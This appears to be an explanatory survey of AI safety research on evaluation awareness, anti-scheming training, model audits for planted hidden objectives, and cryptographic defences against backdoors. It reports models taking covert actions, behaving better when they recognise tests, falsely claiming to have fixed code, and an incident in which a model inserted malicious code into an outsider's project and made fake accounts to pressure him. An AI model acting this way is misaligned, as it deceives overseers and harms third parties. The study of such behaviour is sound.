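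Fable 5.2 had seemed almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other tests. When the automatic grader flagged it for cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the differences mattered.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. This can miss a lot, because a model may register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared models' mentions of testing with their internal representations of being in a test, and found that the two do not necessarily correlate. They are still causally connected, since pushing the representations towards the "test" side made models mention testing more often, though how much more depended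 on the model.

### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to remove scheming from models by training. It defines *scheming* as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because an agenda is hard to observe, the researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

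The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles ban covert actions and strategic deception and require the model to report any violation. A model that cannot comply must refuse openly and refer the problem to a person. Punishment alone might only teach a model to avoid getting caught, so they hoped that reasoning from principles would carry over to situations not covered in training.

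They tested this in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

Deception fell by much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations representative of real use, where a chatbot might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The two evaluations use different methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but suggests evaluation awareness as one possible reason.

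There is good reason to suspect that the models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. After being trained against scheming, they reasoned more often about whether they were in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also made it more aware of tests, so the problem would grow even if developers never trained against scheming.

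Awareness probably can't account for the whole result. If the training had only taught o3 to recognise tests, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognised one, it would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests to cut its rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4%. The training more plausibly made o3 both more honest and better at recognising tests. The published rates don't show how much each contributed.

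### Newer models that attack less

AISI met the same difficulty when it investigated a serious incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test with access to the real internet. It tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported how eight models behaved in 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar opportunities:

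| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
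| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but their stated reasons for not attacking suggest different risks. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if an attack were easier. A developer who looked only at the scores would treat the two models alike.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often and were much more likely to write in their reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, again less often than the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because behaviour and awareness changed together, as they did with the anti-scheming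 training.

A different suspicion, that the results of its actions are fabricated, can make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated that they were fabricated in 89% of runs, and it was correct. It might have been more careful with real software, so its 32% figure may be an overestimate.

But a model can also be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described its real target as a simulated persona. Anthropic separately reported four incidents in which its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

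They also tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary before letting the model continue in a simulation. After about four edits suggesting the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and fall outside the task. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

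A model's answers about how it ought to behave are therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a difficult task. Its written reasoning can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. A monitor that read this reasoning and accepted it could have missed the attack.

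The researchers think the bias came from a drive to complete the assigned task, although their evidence is indirect. If they are right, an auditor who looked only for a secret long-term agenda would have found nothing wrong with the model.

### Auditing models with a planted objective

To test whether an audit can detect a hidden goal, researchers need models known to have one, so they create *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a particular unwanted trait. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of such a model. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a chatbot's answers during training.

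*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of auditors identified the objective. One of their techniques used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numbers into features that people can try to interpret. The auditors looked at which features were active and worked out what the model was pursuing.

This shows that an audit can find a goal that developers have hidden on purpose, but not how likely the same audit is to find a goal that arose by accident. Accidental goals may be harder to find if the way researchers plant traits makes those traits unusually easy to detect, a possibility that Szablewski and colleagues investigated.

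Researchers planted three harmless traits in two small language models: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each trait and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. If some of these models were still easier to audit than others, the main reason could not be how often they showed the trait.

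One auditing method used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's representations. The researchers gave the audited model prompts unrelated to its trait and passed its representations to the oracle. Another language model, which had not been told the trait, then tried to guess it from the oracle's answers.

The success rate varied widely between training methods. The usual method is to train a finished chatbot further on examples of the trait. Szablewski and colleagues also tried adding the trait to the data for one of the original training stages, which is closer to how an accidental trait might arise. These models were usually among the hardest to audit with the oracle.

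The trait was harder still to identify in models that had acquired it by distillation. The oracle method identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in student models trained to imitate them. For students whose teacher had learned the trait from pairs of better and worse responses, the rate was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training examples may leave a distinctive style in a model's representations, and that a student does not inherit this style because it learns only from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers.

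These gaps matter for certification. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 41.1% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 6%. If it finds 5.6%, the chance falls only to 9.5%. A developer who tested the audit on planted goals that were easy to find would put the chance at about 6% when it might be closer to 9.5%.

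Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not reliably make planted traits more realistic. Researchers had hoped it would make a trait harder to find, as it would be after ordinary training. In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing made the trait clearly harder to find twice, clearly easier twice, and made little difference four times. The ranking of training methods also changed with the trait, the base model and the auditing technique. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake-baking trait, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gaps.

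The best results also generally required a copy of the model from before the trait was planted, so that auditors could compare the two. Auditors of commercial models rarely have such a copy, because a goal that arose by accident has no clean "before" version.

The experiment used models with only about 1 billion parameters, too few for sophisticated deception. A preference for Italian food may also leave different traces from a goal that conflicts with the developer's. Szablewski and colleagues expect traits from earlier stages of training to be harder to find, but did not test this. They recommend evaluating auditing methods on models trained in many different ways, including distilled ones. This would give a more realistic range of error rates, but the error rate for an accidental goal could still fall outside it.

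### Behavioural and internal evidence

Even an accurate internal test might not persuade anyone to act. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence can justify a costly response, such as withdrawing a model, only if it rests at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Suppose a deception probe responds strongly whenever someone asks a model about its safety research, but nobody can find anything wrong with the research. According to the essay, the people in charge would not take strong action, even if the probe had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

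No experiment has tested this prediction about people, and one reader replied that interpretability researchers could treat it as a challenge to explain their findings better. It is still plausible, because withdrawing a model is expensive and the error rates of internal tests are very uncertain. A company that wanted to keep its model in use could cite the probe's false-positive rate, or point out that researchers had validated the probe only on planted lies.

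The argument concerns evidence that a model is misaligned. Evidence that it is *not* misaligned raises a different problem, because a clean behavioural record is easy to understand and may persuade people more than it should. Internal evidence may have an advantage here, since the weights that a researcher inspects during a test also produce the model's behaviour everywhere else. But as Santos-Grueiro notes, nobody has established that any particular internal feature corresponds to robust alignment. Researchers whose internal audit finds nothing may therefore have looked for the wrong thing.

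Redwood Research thinks internal methods are mainly valuable for helping people find and interpret behaviour. A suspicious representation can lead researchers to a prompt on which the model does something plainly harmful, and anyone can then check the result. The researchers have to show that they didn't search too aggressively, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also help explain a known incident. It was clear what Mythos 5 did in its attack, but the cause could have been a mistaken belief, a drive to finish the task or something else, and each would need a different fix.

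Internal evidence can change what a developer does even if it doesn't convince everyone. Staff who trust a warning can supervise the model more closely without withdrawing it. They can also use a detector to compare ways of removing misalignment, though this risks training the model to evade the detector. Another option, suggested by Redwood Research, is to agree on the response in advance, perhaps in a binding contract that takes effect if a specified detector gives a specified result. The developer would then have to judge the detector's reliability before knowing whether its own model would fail.

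## Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

An auditor who looks for a hidden goal has to find it before anyone can remove it. But some deliberately planted behaviour can provably be removed even when nobody can tell whether it is there.

A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that makes a model misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers, and work normally on the rest. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its supplier has secretly made it approve every return from a list of favoured people. A test on random taxpayers would rarely include anyone on the list. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method, even one with full access to the weights.

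Goldwasser and colleagues compare their remedy to handwashing. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

### A calculator that corrects itself

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on *program self-correction*. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around after n − 1, as on a clock. It gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. A user who wants x + y can avoid asking for it directly:

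1. Pick a random number u.
2. Use the program to compute x + u and y − u.
3. Use the program to add the two results. The u cancels, which leaves x + y.
4. Repeat with a new u each time and take the most common answer.

All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The correct answer would therefore usually win the vote, even if every wrong round gave the same wrong answer. The chance that the correct answer fails to get a majority is about 1% after 101 rounds and below one in a million after 501. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

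This calculation relies on the errors being scattered. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum that includes one particular x. That is a tiny share of all possible sums, but the second step would then fail every time for that x. A defence therefore has to make each query, taken by itself, look like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't corrupt many such inputs without lowering the program's overall accuracy, which the user can measure.

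### From a calculator to a model

Self-correction works for addition because the right answers to different sums are related in a known way. It can also work for a machine-learning model if the answers the model is meant to predict are related in a similar way.

Suppose the true score is linear, meaning that it adds up points for each of an applicant's features. Such a score changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of possible applicants, so the scores at two points determine the scores everywhere else on the line. To score an applicant x*, the defender picks a random line through x*, gets the model's scores at two other points on it, and extrapolates to x*.

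Suppose the two points lie 80% and 90% of the way from x* to the edge of the permitted range, and the model scores them 7.4 and 7.7. The score rises by 0.3 for every tenth of the way, so at x* it should be 7.4 − 8 × 0.3 = 5.0. This calculation doesn't use the model's score for x*, which an attacker may have changed. If the model is badly wrong on at most one input in six, both scores are good at least two thirds of the time, so the defender can repeat the procedure and take the median.

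The hard part is choosing points that lie on a line through x* but individually look like random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for inputs spread evenly over a convex region. An older defence, *randomised smoothing*, runs the model on inputs close to x* and takes the most common output. It gives no guarantee here, because an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of x* without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

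Cleaning one answer at a time is called *local mitigation*. *Global mitigation* produces an entire clean model. The global method applies to functions of yes/no features, coded as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which multiplies some of the features together. A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every weight is either zero or at least some τ in size, as in a shallow decision tree. The method has three steps:

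1. Query the suspect model to list the parities that have large weights in it.
2. Discard the model and estimate the weight of each listed parity from clean labelled data.
3. Return the weighted sum.

The suspect model influences the result only through the list, and the attacker can't change the list. Suppose some Fourier-heavy function and the suspect model each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the true labels. The root-mean-square difference between the two is then at most τ/3, so no single weight differs by more than that. A parity that matters in the Fourier-heavy function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and every other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. A cut-off between these values gives the same list whatever the attacker did.

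### Nearly the same output either way

As with certified unlearning, the guarantee is about a procedure, so the security definition compares distributions of models. Let G be the distribution of clean models that the procedure produces from a suspect model. The procedure is secure if there is an ideal distribution G*, which may depend on the true data but not on the suspect model, such that for every sufficiently accurate suspect model

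TV(G, G*) ≤ μ(s).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The user can raise the security parameter s for more certainty, which makes μ(s) shrink faster than any power of 1/s. Replacing an honest model with a tampered one can therefore change the probability of any output event, such as the approval of a particular person's tax return, by at most 2μ(s).

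Under the definition, the cleaned model may still misjudge some taxpayers, but the supplier can't choose which ones.

The local methods have a weaker guarantee. With high probability, each answer is within a tolerance δ of an ideal answer, but in the basic version the attacker can control where in that range it falls. A refined version for linear functions uses some clean data to remove any systematic bias, provided the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

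### The price of the guarantee

A user can check the suspect model's accuracy on random labelled examples, but the required accuracy can be very high. For yes/no answers, the global method allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². If the truth is a decision tree of depth 3, τ can be as small as 1/4, which allows one error in 2,304 inputs. At depth 10, τ can be as small as 1/512, which allows about one in 38 million. The tax authority's model is wrong on one return in ten, so it would not qualify in either case.

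The local methods need precise answers because extrapolation magnifies errors. In the example above, if the model had answered 7.41 instead of 7.40, the result would have been 5.09 instead of 5.00, an error nine times as large. Extra features make this worse. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, so the two random points are usually close together and far from x*. If the truth is linear in n features, the model's error on most inputs has to be about 20n times smaller than the error the user will tolerate in the result. For polynomials of degree 2 in 100 features, the theorem requires it to be about four billion times smaller. Goldwasser and colleagues show that rapid growth of this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

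Cleaning also assumes that the true function has a certain structure, which the user generally can't check. Some such assumption is necessary for cleaning to be worthwhile. Suppose the supplier is honest and its model is right on every input. Cleaning the model then amounts to learning the true function with the help of queries to the model. A 2009 theorem shows that if the inputs can have any distribution, learning with queries is essentially no faster than learning from random examples. A cleaning method that worked for every distribution would therefore be essentially no faster than training a new model, and a user willing to train a new model can discard the suspect one.

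With the right structure, removing hidden behaviour can take much less data than learning from scratch. The basic linear method needs no labelled data. The number of queries it makes doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are features.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives another reason not to expect a general method. It considers whether a limited change to a circuit could stop the circuit from leaking information on any prompt in a given range while preserving specified harmless answers. Deciding this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and probably harder.

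### A game with different rules

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a different task, which is to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
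4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could make the two cases look identical, and no defence would be possible. The two papers therefore restrict the attacker in opposite ways:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True function | Fixed by nature | Chosen by the attacker |
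| Input in question | Chosen by the attacker | Drawn at random |
| Access to the model | Its answers only | Its full description |
| Clean labelled data | In some versions | None |
| Aim | An answer that tampering hardly affects | To recognise the trigger |

With unlimited computation, the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game can win reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender learns a new function from the model's outputs on random inputs, uses it to predict the output on the input in question, and compares that prediction with the model's output. The defender can repeat this and take a vote to make the result more reliable. If the class is easy to learn, the defence is also efficient. But for circuits of polynomial size, which can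 express any efficient computation, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions.

For decision trees with random yes/no features, a much faster defence checks the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If f and f* disagree on x*, they also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. When ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 60, so at least one is 30 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting that deep. The defender can flag any input that does.

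### Large networks

These proofs don't yet cover large neural networks. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a talk by one of Goldwasser's co-authors, lists as an open question whether natural language has the structure that self-correction needs. In *Learning Randomized Reductions*, Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such structure and found it in 64 of 80 mathematical functions. One was the sigmoid, a common component of neural networks, but being able to correct one component doesn't make it possible to correct a whole trained network.

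Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied a related problem, in which inputs are designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. They proved that, for classification, detecting such inputs and neutralising them are equivalent defences. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also constructed a generative task for which neutralising is possible but detection is not. This shows that the two defences can differ when many outputs are acceptable, but not that they differ for ordinary chatbots.

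*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) studies a case closer to backdoors in real language models, in which the backdoor enters a model only through the labels of its training examples. A training procedure that installs such a backdoor has learned the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker couldn't install a secret rule that was too hard for the defender to reconstruct. But the theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and a defender who suspects nothing has no labelled triggers to learn from.

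Practical methods for removing backdoors from language models have no comparable proofs, and many begin by finding the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) locates the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. This cut the average success rate of attacks from 95% to 1% with almost no loss of usefulness. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to disable the unknown backdoor without finding its trigger. This approach is based on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal numbers in similar ways.

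### Why a learned goal is different

Self-correction removes rare departures from a model's usual behaviour, so it can't fix a fault in the usual behaviour itself. Suppose the calculator adds one to every result. Its answers to x + u and y − u are each too high by one, and the final addition adds one more. Every round therefore gives x + y + 3, and taking a vote across rounds doesn't remove the error.

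A goal that a chatbot learned in training may likewise affect its answers to ordinary questions. The goal would then also shape its answers to queries on random inputs. The accuracy check would catch the faulty calculator only because someone knows the right sums. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users may pass a check by raters who like being flattered, and a clean model trained on their ratings would flatter too.

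A goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances fits the theory better, and Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They point out that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in their game is random, whereas the circumstances in which a deceptive model misbehaves depend on its architecture and training. A defence that learns a new function from the model's answers is also less convincing against deception, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

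They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches an answer, as the depth check does for decision trees. Such a defence might recognise how a model concludes that it is in training, but they had few examples to build on. They also suggest that the developer of a deceptive model might be able to find the trigger using the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in their game lacks.
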